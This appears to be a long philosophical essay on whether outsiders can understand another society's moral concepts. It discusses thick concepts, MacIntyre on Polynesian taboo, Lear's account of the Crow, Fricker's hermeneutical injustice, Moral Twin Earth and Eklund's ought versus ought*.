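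The other way is to put a second evaluation inside the description. A courageous act, they suggest, is roughly one that is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. Someone who resists a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. To tell courage from foolhardiness, an outsider has to know which goals are good, and how good. Cruelty works similarly if it means causing an *evil*, rather than pain, out of desire for it or indifference to it. On that definition, the surgeons lacked the motives that cruelty requires, and the wasted talent counts as an evil.

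On this analysis, which improves considerably on the older one, the observer may need no special concept of honour. She already has the concepts of good and evil, so she only needs to find out what the villagers think is good, though that may be just as hard to learn. Elstein and Hurka allow that judgements using thin concepts may be hard to reduce to general rules, in which case judgements using thick concepts will be too.

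### The patient observer

Suppose the observer stays for ten years and records every use of "honourable", but never asks why anyone cares about honour. On Stevenson and Hare's two-part account, she should eventually predict new uses of the word as well as a villager does. McDowell would expect her to do well with familiar cases but keep making mistakes with unfamiliar ones. According to Elstein and Hurka, she would fail if she recorded only descriptions, but could succeed once she learned what the villagers considered good.

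This test would be very hard to run. Kirchin points out that the observer must not imagine being a villager or draw on her own ideas of honour, because she would then be relying on more than description. Anthropologists do both all the time. Evans-Pritchard consulted the poison oracle about his own household, so we can't tell from his success in learning Zande concepts whether description alone would have been enough. Even an observer who followed the rules might succeed by luck, or fail because her list was still too short.

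Kirchin doubts that an outsider limited to neutral concepts would get far in learning another society's moral words. Concepts such as *chair*, *table* and *left* are clearly neutral, but she would also want *forbidden*, *similar* and *justified*, which he doubts are free of evaluation. It seems strange to impose this limit on someone who is trying to understand what other people value.

A real visitor, however, can ask the person explaining a norm what it is for and compare it with things he cares about himself. Hare and McDowell disagree about whether he needs to do this, but neither gives any reason to think it would fail.

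### Understanding a concern without sharing it

Bernard Williams sometimes seems to require more of the outsider than McDowell does. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, trace his view to a class on moral philosophy that Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and Basil Mitchell held in Oxford in 1954. Williams took from it the idea that an outsider can't see how people extend a thick concept from one case to the next unless she shares the evaluative perspective that gives the concept its point.

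"Shares" could mean she has to agree with the villagers' verdicts. But Williams also recommended what he called the ethnographic stance, in which a person "understands from the inside a conceptual system" while knowing there are alternatives. Someone can do this by imagining how things look to the people who live by the system, without living by it herself.

Kirchin explains how this is possible by distinguishing a particular verdict from the general interest behind it. He imagines an anthropologist who visits two peoples. The first have our concept of a taboo, though they apply it to different foods and games. The second have a concept Kirchin calls "schmaboo". It applies only to the activities of physically disabled people, and only until dark, and schmaboo acts are punished by death. The anthropologist would never sincerely call anything schmaboo. But she knows what it is to treat some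 acts as unacceptable, and she can use that knowledge, together with imagination and some pretence, to work out how the concept is used and why.

Gopal Sreenivasan's *Understanding Alien Morals* (2001) examines an argument that an outsider must come to agree with the people she understands. Susan Hurley had adapted the argument from Davidson's principle of charity. If the outsider matches a tribe's moral sentences with sentences she believes herself, her reasons for believing hers are also reasons for believing theirs. She and the tribe would therefore recognise enough common reasons to support the tribe's outlook.

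Sreenivasan, whom Koons quotes at length, replies with an invented tribe that is fiercely proud of its supposed superiority. Calling things "plonk" is partly an expression of this pride, and if a person is plonk, his interests count for no more than an animal's. To master the word, an outsider has to know the part pride plays in its use, including what the tribe is proud of and how it shows its pride, but she doesn't have to believe that the tribe is superior. She can borrow the word into her own language and conclude, unlike the tribe, that nobody is plonk.

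Koons concludes, much as Kuhn did, that people can understand a word without having an equivalent for it. They can "go native", as learners of German do with *gemütlich*, or rely on a long definition like those Evans-Pritchard gave for Zande words.

Sreenivasan's reply to Hurley is convincing, but his example and Kirchin's are both easier than most real cases would be. Schmaboo is a taboo with some extra conditions, and plonk depends on pride and contempt, which nearly everyone has felt. The physician of Salerno had no single concept that close to the patient's right to refuse, but he had several that were fairly close, including the petitioner's right and the bargain between healer and patient. He might have needed more time to learn it rather than a different method.

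### When reflection destroys knowledge

A person can also understand a concept without being able to use it. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, compares people who have lost a moral outlook to an anthropologist or historian studying one. They can still understand its concepts "from without", but they can no longer judge by them. In other work he calls this a disengaged grasp of a concept. People with an engaged grasp are prepared to apply the concept themselves and share the concerns that give the concept its point.

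The distinction helps to explain one of Williams's most disputed claims. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* he imagined a "hypertraditional" society that is as uniform as possible and rarely reflects. Its members can use thick concepts carefully. For example, they withdraw an accusation of infidelity if they find that the woman broke no agreement. Williams thought that when they correctly judge someone unfaithful, they *know* it, so long as we treat the judgement as part of their way of life and not as an attempt to describe the world independently of any human point of view.

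If they then meet people who live differently, and begin to ask whether their own way of sorting acts is the right one, some may find that they can no longer think in the old terms. Because they can't make the old judgements, they lose the knowledge those judgements expressed. Williams concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

Moore points out that there are harmless cases of this. A juggler who thinks about what his hands are doing may drop the balls, and a flustered student in an exam who wonders why she is about to write "Early Gothic" may stop knowing that it is the right answer. But both could in principle recover their knowledge while still reflecting on it. In Williams's case people can't, because reflection has removed their commitment to the outlook that gave the concept its point. A young woman who returns to the village after years in a city might still predict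 every judgment the villagers make about honour, but be unable to call anyone dishonourable and mean it.

Moore uses the example against the two-part account. If "dishonourable" were a description plus an attitude, the woman would have lost only the attitude. She could go on sorting the same acts under a neutral word and would still know everything she knew before. Kirchin adds that nobody would bother, since people grouped those acts together only because they cared about honour. This is a good objection to Hare, but Elstein and Hurka can answer it. On their analysis, the woman has stopped believing that certain things are good, so she no longer knows that they are, because knowing something requires believing it.

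It is also unclear how often reflection weakens people's confidence in their moral concepts. In *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge* (2009), Pryor defends Williams by arguing that people can't show that a thick concept is the best one to use without begging the question or saying something empty. Noticing this can make them less confident in the concept. Kirchin thinks Williams is too pessimistic. A person who compares how much pain two societies cause, whom they marginalize and how long their people live may become more confident in her own concepts. That seems right for concepts such as cruelty, but it is hard to see how life expectancy could justify a rule about where people sleep.

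### Beings with different emotions

The outsiders discussed so far all have human emotions, so they could compare honour or plonk with something in their own lives. Koons considers beings without human emotions. He takes McDowell to hold that such beings could not follow our moral concepts, but McDowell does not go that far in the passage Koons quotes.

Koons imagines Martians with a moral concept he labels Φ. Now and then a human does something that makes every Martian nearby run away screaming and commit suicide. The Martians call these acts Φ, but humans can find no pattern in them and can't predict the next one. Koons thinks humans would still have a duty to avoid them. If a Martian warned a human that an act would be Φ, it would be wicked for the human to reply that the word meant nothing to him. He should defer to those who can use it.

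Deference has limits, though. If the Martians tell a man that another of their concepts requires him to kill his mother, he can't simply take their word for it. He can argue with them about what he ought to do, for example by pointing out that his mother doesn't want to die. If neither side persuades the other, there may still be a right answer. Koons compares this to creatures who find their way by echoes and can't be convinced that a woman is blushing, even though she is.

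Koons doubts that a difference in emotions would prevent someone from learning a concept. He accepts that moral concepts are shapeless, but argues that this shows only that people need the concept of cruelty to pick out cruel acts, not that they need any particular emotion. The concept of belief is probably shapeless too, since very different machines could all have beliefs and have nothing else relevant in common. Yet nobody thinks that recognising a belief requires a special emotion.

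He also gives examples of people who understand moral concerns they don't share. The murderer Robert Harris killed for thrills, and knew it was wrong but did not care. A psychopath in prison understood a psychologist well enough to manipulate him. Successful swindlers often know exactly what their victims value.

These cases show that a person can follow a moral concept without caring about what it protects. They don't show that a person could do so without trying to understand other people's concerns, since a swindler spends much of his time trying to understand them. They also show little about Martians, because Harris grew up among human beings and presumably felt some of what they feel. Even the psychopath's awareness, in the account that Koons quotes, was probably limited to what was useful to him at the time.

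Koons admits that some concepts may be closed to a whole species. A stroke that damages the left parietal lobe can leave patients unable to tell left from right or do the simplest arithmetic. Other intelligent beings might have concepts that are as basic to them as left and right are to us but that no human brain can grasp, and we would not know that we lacked them.

### A norm that nobody could explain

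Suppose the visitor from the year 3500 spends a month trying to teach a present-day listener a moral word that nobody today understands. If Hare is right, she can explain it by describing the acts it applies to. If Elstein and Hurka are right, she may also have to tell him what her people think is good. McDowell and Williams would expect him to ask why her people care about such things and to imagine caring about them himself. He might learn slowly and still reject the norm, but none of these accounts implies that he must fail to learn the word.

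The outsider would be bound to fail only if no one could grasp the concept without sharing the concern behind it, and he could neither acquire that concern nor imagine having it. Even if the concept does require the concern, he might come to share it by living among the people who have it, as converts and adopted children often do. If it does not, he might learn to apply the word correctly without any feeling for it, as Harris did with "wrong".

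Nobody has shown that both conditions hold for any human morality. The first is doubtful even for plonk. The second is most plausible for Koons's Martians, so it might apply to descendants whose emotions had become very different from ours. If people in 3500 still feel pride, fear and shame, a listener today could start learning their moral words from those shared emotions.

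## 1981 to 2007: how moral concepts are lost and gained

Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that people always know what their moral words are for, so a listener who asks may not find out. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that people can keep using a moral word after losing the beliefs that gave it sense, and that people today may be using "ought" this way. Part of his evidence came from the Pacific.

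### Taboo

MacIntyre's story begins with James Cook's third voyage, which left England in 1776. The sailors thought Polynesian sexual customs were lax, so they were astonished that men and women were strictly forbidden to eat together. When they asked why, people told them it was taboo. The word seemed to give a reason, but when the sailors asked what it meant, they got no answer they could follow. MacIntyre suggested that the people they asked didn't really understand it either. He found support for this in the events of 1819, when the Hawaiian king Kamehameha II abolished the taboos with what MacIntyre considered remarkable ease.

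He proposed that taboo rules often go through two stages. At first they belong to a wider set of beliefs about the world that makes sense of them. Later, people lose the beliefs but keep the rules, which come to look arbitrary. Unless someone finds a new justification, the rules lose their authority, and a king can abolish them.

MacIntyre then imagined modern philosophers analyzing the Polynesian word. One would say that "taboo" names a special property that people detect by intuition. Another would say that "this is taboo" means roughly "I disapprove of this; do so as well". Neither would notice that the word was a relic. MacIntyre thought that twentieth-century theories of "good" and "right" made the same mistake, and he asked why we shouldn't think of Nietzsche as "the Kamehameha II of the European tradition".

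The two halves of the story come from different places. Cook recorded the word "taboo" in Tonga in 1777, when his dinner guests would not sit down or eat. According to an essay in New York University's Keywords, he wrote that it had "a very comprehensive meaning" but generally signified "forbidden". Tonga is about 5,000 kilometres from Hawaii, so a Tongan's failure to explain the word is poor evidence of what Hawaiians understood forty years later.

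It is also poor evidence about Tongans. The visitor to Salerno couldn't fully explain why a patient may refuse treatment, although she used the concept without difficulty. The sailors also knew little of the language and may have lacked the concept. In *Taboo and Emotional Ambivalence*, Freud thought the word "taboo" was hard to translate because modern Europeans no longer have the idea, though he believed the Romans expressed it with their word *sacer*.

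Herman (1996), in *The Dread Taboo, Human Sacrifice, and Pearl Harbor*, argues that the British were in effect imposing a taboo of their own, on private property, when Cook's men fired on Hawaiians who pulled nails out of the ships. A Hawaiian who asked why a nail mattered so much might have got an equally baffling answer, but nobody would infer from it that the British had forgotten what theft was.

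Hawaiians could give reasons for their taboos. High-ranking chiefs traced their descent from the gods, and in a talk reported in the Captain Cook Society's *Tapu and Divinity and Their Depiction*, the anthropologist Adrienne Kaeppler explains taboos as protection against the dangers of a chief's sacred power, or *mana*. The nineteenth-century Hawaiian historian Samuel Kamakau, quoted by Images of Old Hawaiʻi, wrote that the eating taboo separated what everyone might have from what belonged to the gods. His explanation is easy to understand, though he was a small child in 1819 and wrote decades later, so we can't infer from him what an ordinary Hawaiian would have said in Cook's time.

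### The feast of 1819

The abolition was also less easy than MacIntyre supposed. Rhodes and Greene describe it in *A Cultural History of Three Traditional Hawaiian Sites*. Until he died in May 1819, the first Kamehameha executed people caught breaking the taboos. By custom, people ignored the taboos while they mourned a king, and his heir then restored them. His son Liholiho, now Kamehameha II, put off restoring them for months. Ka'ahumanu, the dead king's favourite wife, had declared herself co-ruler and wanted the taboos abolished. The taboos barred her, as a woman, from the temples, where the chiefs may have discussed affairs of state.

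That autumn Liholiho, who had been drinking to settle his nerves, sat down and ate at the women's table during a feast. With the high priest's support, he then ordered the temples and images destroyed. His cousin Kekuaokalani, the keeper of the war god, led a revolt to defend the old religion, but the king's better-armed troops defeated him in battle.

Kamakau, in a passage quoted by Young (2018), says that few chiefs favoured free eating, and that many chiefs and commoners, including some who had already broken the taboo, wanted it kept. Rhodes and Greene report that people hid images in caves, kept honouring their household gods, and in some places were still worshipping in secret in 1826.

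Scholars disagree about why the court acted. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, whose explanation is the closest to MacIntyre's, blamed "cultural fatigue" with a religion that had grown too elaborate. Malcolm Webb and William Davenport emphasise money and power. The chiefs were in debt for foreign goods, the priesthoods used up food and labour, and priests could weaken a ruler by reading the omens against him. Stephenie Levin concludes that the court was strengthening its own authority rather than clearing away beliefs that people had already rejected.

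MacIntyre is right that some Hawaiians had begun to doubt the taboos. They had seen foreigners break them without coming to harm, and some had secretly done the same. Even the high priest seems to have found the religion inconsistent. But doubting a rule is different from failing to understand it. A woman who eats pork in secret to see whether the gods will punish her understands what the taboo is about. MacIntyre also said that the abolition left a moral vacuum, which missionaries from New England soon filled. That suggests the taboos had played a large part in Hawaiians' moral lives.

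### Has "ought" become a relic?

Even if MacIntyre is wrong about Hawaii, he could be right about modern moral language. He opens *After Virtue* with a parable, which Malik retells in *The Unravelling of Morality*. After a series of environmental disasters, mobs burn laboratories and kill scientists. Later generations try to revive science from the surviving fragments. They memorise what is left of the periodic table and argue about relativity without realising that they don't understand the beliefs behind the words.

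MacIntyre thought something similar had happened to morality. For Aristotle and his medieval followers, human beings had a purpose, and the virtues were the qualities they needed to fulfil it. To them, "he ought to be brave" was like "a plough ought to be sharp". Elizabeth Anscombe had argued in 1958 that Christianity turned this "ought" into a law given by God, and that modern philosophers kept the idea of a moral law after giving up the idea of a God who made it. MacIntyre put more emphasis on the loss of the idea that humans have a purpose, which he blamed on the Enlightenment. He thought this loss explained why arguments about abortion or war never end.

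In *Can We Be Both Modern and Virtuous?*, the anthropologist James Laidlaw (2016) gives a good reply to MacIntyre. MacIntyre complains that people now use moral words to manipulate one another, and expects his readers to be disturbed. But if their moral language were empty, they would not see why manipulation is worse than honest persuasion. MacIntyre also doesn't explain how he alone escaped the general confusion.

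Laidlaw's reply does not rule out the weaker claim that people have inherited moral words whose original justification they no longer accept. This is surely true of some words, but people may have found new justifications for them since. A doctor who says that a surgeon ought to have asked first can defend this without mentioning the purpose of human life. Endless arguments do not show that the words are meaningless either, since people who disagree about abortion often understand each other quite well.

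A better test is whether people can apply a word to new cases. MacIntyre's imaginary scientists could recite the periodic table but couldn't predict how a new compound would behave. Modern speakers easily saw that tormenting a classmate by text message was cruel, without being taught a rule about text messages, so "cruel" passes the test. "Ought" is harder to test, because people readily apply it to new cases but often disagree about the result.

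### Growing up in two languages

MacIntyre went on to ask how someone could understand and judge a morality from outside. His answer depends on what he called practices, complex cooperative activities such as chess, farming and medicine. People can play chess for money, which they could also earn in other ways. But chess also has goods of its own, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination, and MacIntyre thought that only people who take part can properly recognise them. Kazakov (2021), in *Exclusion and Legitimacy*, gives the example of a dozen electric guitars that differ greatly in quality but look so similar that an experienced maker can tell which are good while an outsider cannot.

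Laidlaw explains that by a "tradition" MacIntyre means practices, a long-running argument about what they are for, and ways of teaching them to the next generation. In *Relativism, Power and Philosophy* (1985), MacIntyre considered people who grew up on the border between two traditions and spoke both languages. One of his examples is a town in the north of Ireland that has two names. The Irish name, Doire Columcille, means St Columba's oak grove and recalls a Catholic community going back to the sixth century, while "Londonderry" recalls the Protestant settlement of the seventeenth century. A translator can swap the names because they refer to the same place, but a speaker who swaps them sides with the other community.

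Disputes about land raise the same difficulty. Suppose a settler fences a field that has never belonged to anyone. Speakers of one language would say he has acquired unowned property, while speakers of the other would say he has seized common land that nobody could own. A person who speaks both languages can explain each description but has no neutral third language in which to decide between them.

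MacIntyre had some experience of this himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* reports that he learned Scots Gaelic from an aunt. He later contrasted the Gaelic culture that had helped form him, one of farmers, fishermen and storytellers, with a modern "culture of theories rather than stories".

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that an adult can reach the same position by learning a "second first language". Like Kuhn's student of phlogiston, she learns it as a child would, but by living with its speakers. She can then tell which of its sentences have no equivalent in her first language. Against Davidson, he held that this gives her good reason to say that the speakers' concepts differ from her own.

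She may also be able to judge between the traditions. Sometimes a tradition can't solve a problem that, by its own standards, it should be able to solve. If a rival tradition can solve the problem and also explain why the first was bound to fail, members of the first have good reason, by their own standards, to learn from the rival. MacIntyre's main example is Thomas Aquinas, who combined Aristotle's philosophy with Augustine's Christianity in the thirteenth century. This is an answer to the fourth failure in the physician's case, in which neither side accepts the authority the other appeals to. The physician of Salerno might reject the visitor's standards and still discover that lying to patients was defeating his own aims, perhaps because patients had stopped believing good news.

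Malik objects that MacIntyre ties people so closely to their traditions that they could hardly criticise those traditions. That seems unfair to the early version of the theory, in which traditions contain constant argument. But Laidlaw shows that MacIntyre later left less room for argument, writing that rational enquiry needs a community "from which dissent has been excluded". Peña (2019), in *Alasdair Agonistes*, adds that MacIntyre's way of dividing up intellectual history faces a problem like one biologists have in classifying living things.

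A more serious difficulty is that an unjust tradition need not fail by its own standards. A slave-owning society could solve every problem it recognised for centuries if it did not count the slaves' suffering as a problem. MacIntyre can say that such a society might eventually fail, but a critic should be able to call it unjust before then.

### The Crow and the coup-stick

People can also lose the use of a moral concept while still believing in it and understanding it. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear describes how this happened to the Crow, who hunted buffalo on the northern plains of the United States until the government pressed them to settle on a reservation in the late nineteenth century.

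In a 2007 review of Lear's book in The New York Review of Books, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor explains what the Crow lost. A coup was a feat of bravery in battle. In the most important kind, a warrior planted a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy to mark a line, which he then had to hold or die. The Crow gave the highest honour to men with many coups, such as their chief, Plenty Coups. Lear suggests that this bravery mattered so much because the Crow followed the buffalo, so they had no fixed borders and had to make their enemies respect a moving one.

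On the reservation there was no hunting and no war between tribes. A Crow warrior could still push a stick into the ground, but he would not be defending anything, and he couldn't even try to count coups and fail. Lear compares two ways of not getting a buffalo burger. A customer may order one and learn that the last buffalo is dead, or he may live in a world with no restaurants, where nothing he says could be an order. The warrior was in the second position.

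Near the end of his life, Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened." Lear reads this as more than an expression of sadness. He suggests that nothing happened because the Crow had made sense of events through hunting and war, and nothing they did on the reservation could count as an event in those terms. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

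A critic could answer that Plenty Coups was speaking more loosely. In the version published by Frank Linderman, the Montana writer who recorded his story, he soon adds, "You saw what happened to us when the buffalo went away." That sounds like someone who doesn't want to talk about a painful time. But Lear's account of the coup-stick would still be convincing if Plenty Coups had never said those four words.

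Lear writes that the Crow "lost the concepts" with which they would have told their story. They still understood coups, since Plenty Coups could explain them to Linderman, but on the reservation there was nothing that even the most devoted traditionalist could call a coup. Their position differed from that of Moore's outsiders, and from that of the woman who came back to her village from the city, because her village still had a use for the word "dishonourable".

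### Hoping for a good that nobody can describe

As a boy, Plenty Coups had gone into the wilderness to seek a dream, as was the custom. The dream foretold that the Crow way of life would end, but that the people would survive if they learned to listen like the chickadee, which watches others and learns from them. It didn't reveal what sort of life would follow. Lear calls the resulting attitude radical hope, a commitment to a future good that one lacks the concepts to understand.

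Such hope requires a new idea of courage. A Crow warrior had shown courage by standing beside his stick. Lear argues that Plenty Coups showed it by facing the collapse of his world without despair or comforting illusions. He led his people into farming, allied them with the United States against rival tribes, and urged the young to go to university so that white people could not use what they knew to oppress the Crow. In the early twentieth century he led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large territories.

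Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say whether he or Plenty Coups was right. Taylor thinks Lear's own evidence favours Plenty Coups, who cooperated warily and understood the situation better. Taylor accepts that people can hope to come through without knowing what that will mean, but he doubts that such hope can last without faith in something, such as God, history or human resilience.

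If the hope is only for some good that nobody can yet conceive, almost any outcome could count as fulfilling it. A government agent could have told the Crow that giving up their language and land was the good they had been waiting for. Plenty Coups could have rejected this, because he had said plainly that he wanted to save their country. His hope was radical in leaving open how the Crow would live, but it still required that they keep their land and remain a people. That more limited hope seems much easier to defend.

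### Naming a wrong

Concepts are gained as well as lost. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) discusses a case from Susan Brownmiller's history of the American women's movement. Carmita Wood worked for eight years in a physics department at Cornell University. An eminent professor repeatedly brushed against her breasts, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs, asked for a transfer but didn't get one, developed pains in her neck and back, and eventually left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had quit. She didn't know how to describe what had happened and gave personal reasons, and the office turned her down.

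Wood then went to Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell in which students had described similar experiences. The women around Farley found that they had all been through something like it and had never told anyone. They decided to hold a public meeting in 1975 and needed a name for its subject. They tried "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but wanted a term that covered subtle as well as blatant behaviour, and settled on "sexual harassment".

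Before then, Wood could have described the kiss, the touching and her own fear in ordinary English. But she couldn't easily convey that these things made up a single wrong, that it had to do with her job, and that it was happening to other women too. Calling it flirting would have made it sound harmless, and it went down on the official's form as a personal matter.

Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice, from the Greek word for interpreting. A person suffers it when she finds it hard to make sense of an important part of her experience because people like her have had too little say in shaping society's shared concepts. The professor may have lacked the concept too, but that did him no harm. Fricker also describes a woman in the 1960s who blamed herself for her misery after giving birth until she heard other women discuss postnatal depression.

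In *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), Rebecca Mason replies that Fricker treats the concepts of the powerful as if they were everyone's. A group may understand its own experience well while the people in charge refuse to learn its terms. This correction is important because it means we can infer little about what a claimant knows from an official's failure to understand her. Mason's point fits Wood's case less well. Wood knew that the professor had treated her badly, but by Brownmiller's account the women had never compared their experiences, so they had no shared terms to offer anyone.

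The new term "sexual harassment" caught on partly because it was easy to explain. Both words were old, and people already understood bullying, unwanted advances and the power of a boss. American law had also banned sex discrimination in employment in 1964, which gave courts and regulators something to build on. By 1980, federal guidelines covered demands for sex in return for a job and conduct that made a workplace hostile. An employee could now make a formal complaint of sexual harassment, which Wood could not have done in 1974, however well she had described what happened.

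### Practices that do not exist yet

Many moral concepts depend on practices, but understanding a concept requires less than using it. Nobody can count coups any more, but readers today can learn what it was from a few paragraphs because they know about courage, boundaries and war. A servant in Salerno in 1200 would have recognised what the professor did in the lift. To understand why it gave Wood a claim to unemployment benefit, she would have needed a longer explanation, beginning with wages, employment law and the idea that an employer must treat men and women alike.

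A visitor from the year 3500 might therefore have to describe many institutions before she could explain one norm. Some of these institutions might have developed around technologies that nobody has invented yet. If the institutions resembled courts, schools or families, a patient listener could probably follow her.

He would have more trouble if the norm protected a good that people can recognise only by taking part in a practice, as MacIntyre thought was true of chess. He could repeat what she told him, but he would be like the man looking at the twelve guitars. To learn more he would need to take up the practice, which might require equipment, teachers and other participants. One visitor could perhaps teach him a game like chess, but she could not supply a whole profession or a new kind of family, with the customs people had worked out over several generations.

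## 1991 to 2026: whether another society could have a different "ought"

A visitor from the year 3500 who can't explain what is wrong with an act can still tell her listener that it is wrong, and he would then know that she condemns it and thinks he ought not to do it. "Wrong" and "ought" are thin concepts, which describe so little that any society with a morality might seem bound to have them. Some philosophers have asked whether even "ought" could differ from one society to another, and whether anything would then make ours the one to follow.

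### Hare's missionary

R. M. Hare gave an early reason to think that thin concepts are easy to translate between societies. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and looks up their word for "good" in his grammar book. The translation is accurate, because the islanders use the word as their most general term of praise. They are surprised only that he calls meek and gentle people good, since they are used to praising people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average.

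Hare thought the missionary and the islanders understand each other and disagree. If "good" merely described people, the missionary's word might mean something like "gentle" and the islanders' something like "fierce". They could then agree that a famous scalp-hunter was fierce and not gentle, and would have nothing left to argue about. Hare concluded that people use "good" mainly to commend.

On this view, the translation depends on how people use the word, not on what they apply it to. So if Cooper's islanders really condemn people for odd piles of yams, Hare would have to accept that they think such piles are morally wrong.

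### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1980s, Richard Boyd and some other American philosophers argued that moral words refer to natural properties, and they compared "good" with "water". People who used the word "water" were talking about H2O for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemistry, because that was the substance they were dealing with. Boyd proposed that a moral word likewise refers to whatever natural property regulates its use. In an example from the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), if people's praise tends to follow whatever maximizes happiness, then "right" refers to maximizing happiness.

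Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1991 with a variation on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. People there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ. If one of them says water isn't H2O, she isn't contradicting anybody on Earth.

On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticize one another, but a different property regulates their use of the words. On Earth the property is consequentialist, meaning it depends on an act's results, while on Moral Twin Earth it is deontological, and an act can lack it even if it would have the best results. Suppose someone from Earth says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it isn't. On Boyd's account both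 can be correct, because they are talking about different properties. Horgan and Timmons think the two speakers plainly disagree, and conclude that Boyd's account must be wrong.

Horgan and Timmons (1996) gave a similar argument about humans and Martians in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. If the two species met, they would trade, learn each other's languages and argue about morals. Horgan and Timmons also applied the argument to Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick. According to Putnam, Nozick thought that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally impermissible. If the two men's moral standards fit different theories, Boyd's account seems to imply that they only appeared to disagree.

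Boyd's defenders have mostly questioned the example. David Merli argued in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the example leaves out details and loses its force once someone fills them in. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that people's intuitions about it are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

The intuition is very hard to resist for Putnam and Nozick, who paid taxes to the same government, but weaker for societies that have nothing to do with each other. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) doubts that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs would really have disagreed over whether it is permissible to cut the heart out of a sacrificial victim. He welcomes this result. If *n* communities all disagree and none has better evidence than the rest, each has at best a 1-in-*n* chance of being right. But if each community's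 history gives it moral concepts that fit most of what it applies them to, they can all be mostly right.

English speakers once used "meat" for food of any kind, so someone who says today that bread isn't meat does not contradict a medieval baker. On this view, if a different property gradually came to regulate the word "wrong", people in 3500 could likewise say that slavery was not wrong without contradicting us. That is hard to believe, because reformers and conservatives in every generation between would have argued with each other using the same word, and it would be hard to identify the generation in which they stopped disagreeing.

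### Ought and ought*

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asked what would follow if two such societies didn't contradict each other. *The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) repeats the book's central scenario, in which another society speaks a language much like English. Its words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same normative role as ours, meaning that they guide action in the same way, such as by settling what to do, but they apply to different acts. The members of this society, whom Eklund elsewhere calls the Others, may be exactly right about what they "ought" to do in their sense, and do it, without doing what they ought to do in ours.

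Philosophers write the Others' word as "ought*". Suppose that a patient in a hospital on the border between the two societies refuses a transfusion that would save her life, and that both of these statements are true:

1. Her doctor ought to respect the refusal.
2. Her doctor ought* to override it.

The statements are consistent, because they concern different properties, but the doctor can't act on both. She speaks both languages and knows that both statements are true. So she asks which word to follow:

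3. Which ought she to follow? She ought to do what she ought to do, so she ought to respect the refusal.
4. Which ought* she to follow? She ought* to do what she ought* to do, so she ought* to override it.

The wording of each question settles its answer, and the two answers conflict. Asking for a reason to prefer one word doesn't help, because she will find reasons to follow "ought" and reasons* to follow "ought*". She doesn't need more information either. The two societies are equally good at discovering the truth, and they have discovered different truths.

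Some odd concepts do not cause this trouble. Eklund invents "ought+", which applies to everything a person ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. Someone deciding whether to help on a Thursday can ignore ought+. Ought* is different because a whole society uses it to settle what to do, and that use is part of what the word means.

It would be hard to tell whether a real society was like this. The Others could instead share our "ought" and hold strange opinions about transfusions. An anthropologist would hear the same conversations either way, just as "yawl" in Davidson's example could be a mistake about the boat or a different use of the word.

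### A question nobody can ask

Some philosophers accept that there is what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, and nothing further to find out. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, writes that this may be his own view. The view does not satisfy those he calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some ways of acting. They want to say that a cruel man is getting something wrong even if he does what he ought* to do.

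The scenario leaves the ardent realist two bad options. She can admit that nothing privileges our concepts over the Others', but then she is no longer an ardent realist. Or she can insist that there is a further question about which concepts get things right, but then she has to say what it is. She assumes the answer if she asks which concepts we ought to use, and she asks a different question if she uses purely descriptive terms. For example, some metaphysicians think that certain properties are more fundamental than others, but the doctor has no obvious reason to care which of the two properties is more fundamental.

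In *How to choose normative concepts*, Lau (2022) compares this to asking two groups to pick out the objects in a bag that have some unknown normative property. One group takes the cubes and the other takes the spheres. Both groups can check which objects are cubes, but nobody has explained what being a cube has to do with the normative property.

The ardent realist might conclude that the question is real but inexpressible. In *Reply to Critics*, Eklund finds this hard to accept. If nobody can think the question, nobody understands what the realist is claiming, and if people can think it, the realist has to explain why they can't put it into words.

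### Making the role fix the reference

The ardent realist could instead argue that the scenario is impossible. If a concept's normative role determines what it refers to, then the Others' word, which has the same role as "ought", refers to the same property, and the two societies mean the same thing. At least one of them is then mistaken about the transfusion, and they are in the same position as Hare's missionary and the islanders.

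Eklund thinks this is an ardent realist's best hope, though he doesn't claim that it works. Leading theories of reference, including Boyd's, give weight to things besides a word's role in guiding action. It also seems mysterious how moving people to act could make a word refer to one property rather than another.

Even if normative role fixes reference, a similar problem can return. Another society's concepts might have slightly different roles from ours, or the society might be so unlike ours that none of its moral words corresponds to any of ours. Each role might fix a reference, and there would still seem to be a question about which concepts to live by. Eklund calls this problem an embarrassment of riches, and suggests that the ardent realist could reply that only one of any set of competing roles is connected to a normative property. Drake (2020), in *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing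 Normative Concepts"*, points out that the realist also needs that role to belong to *our* "ought". He adds that many readers will see little reason to believe that normative properties are so scarce.

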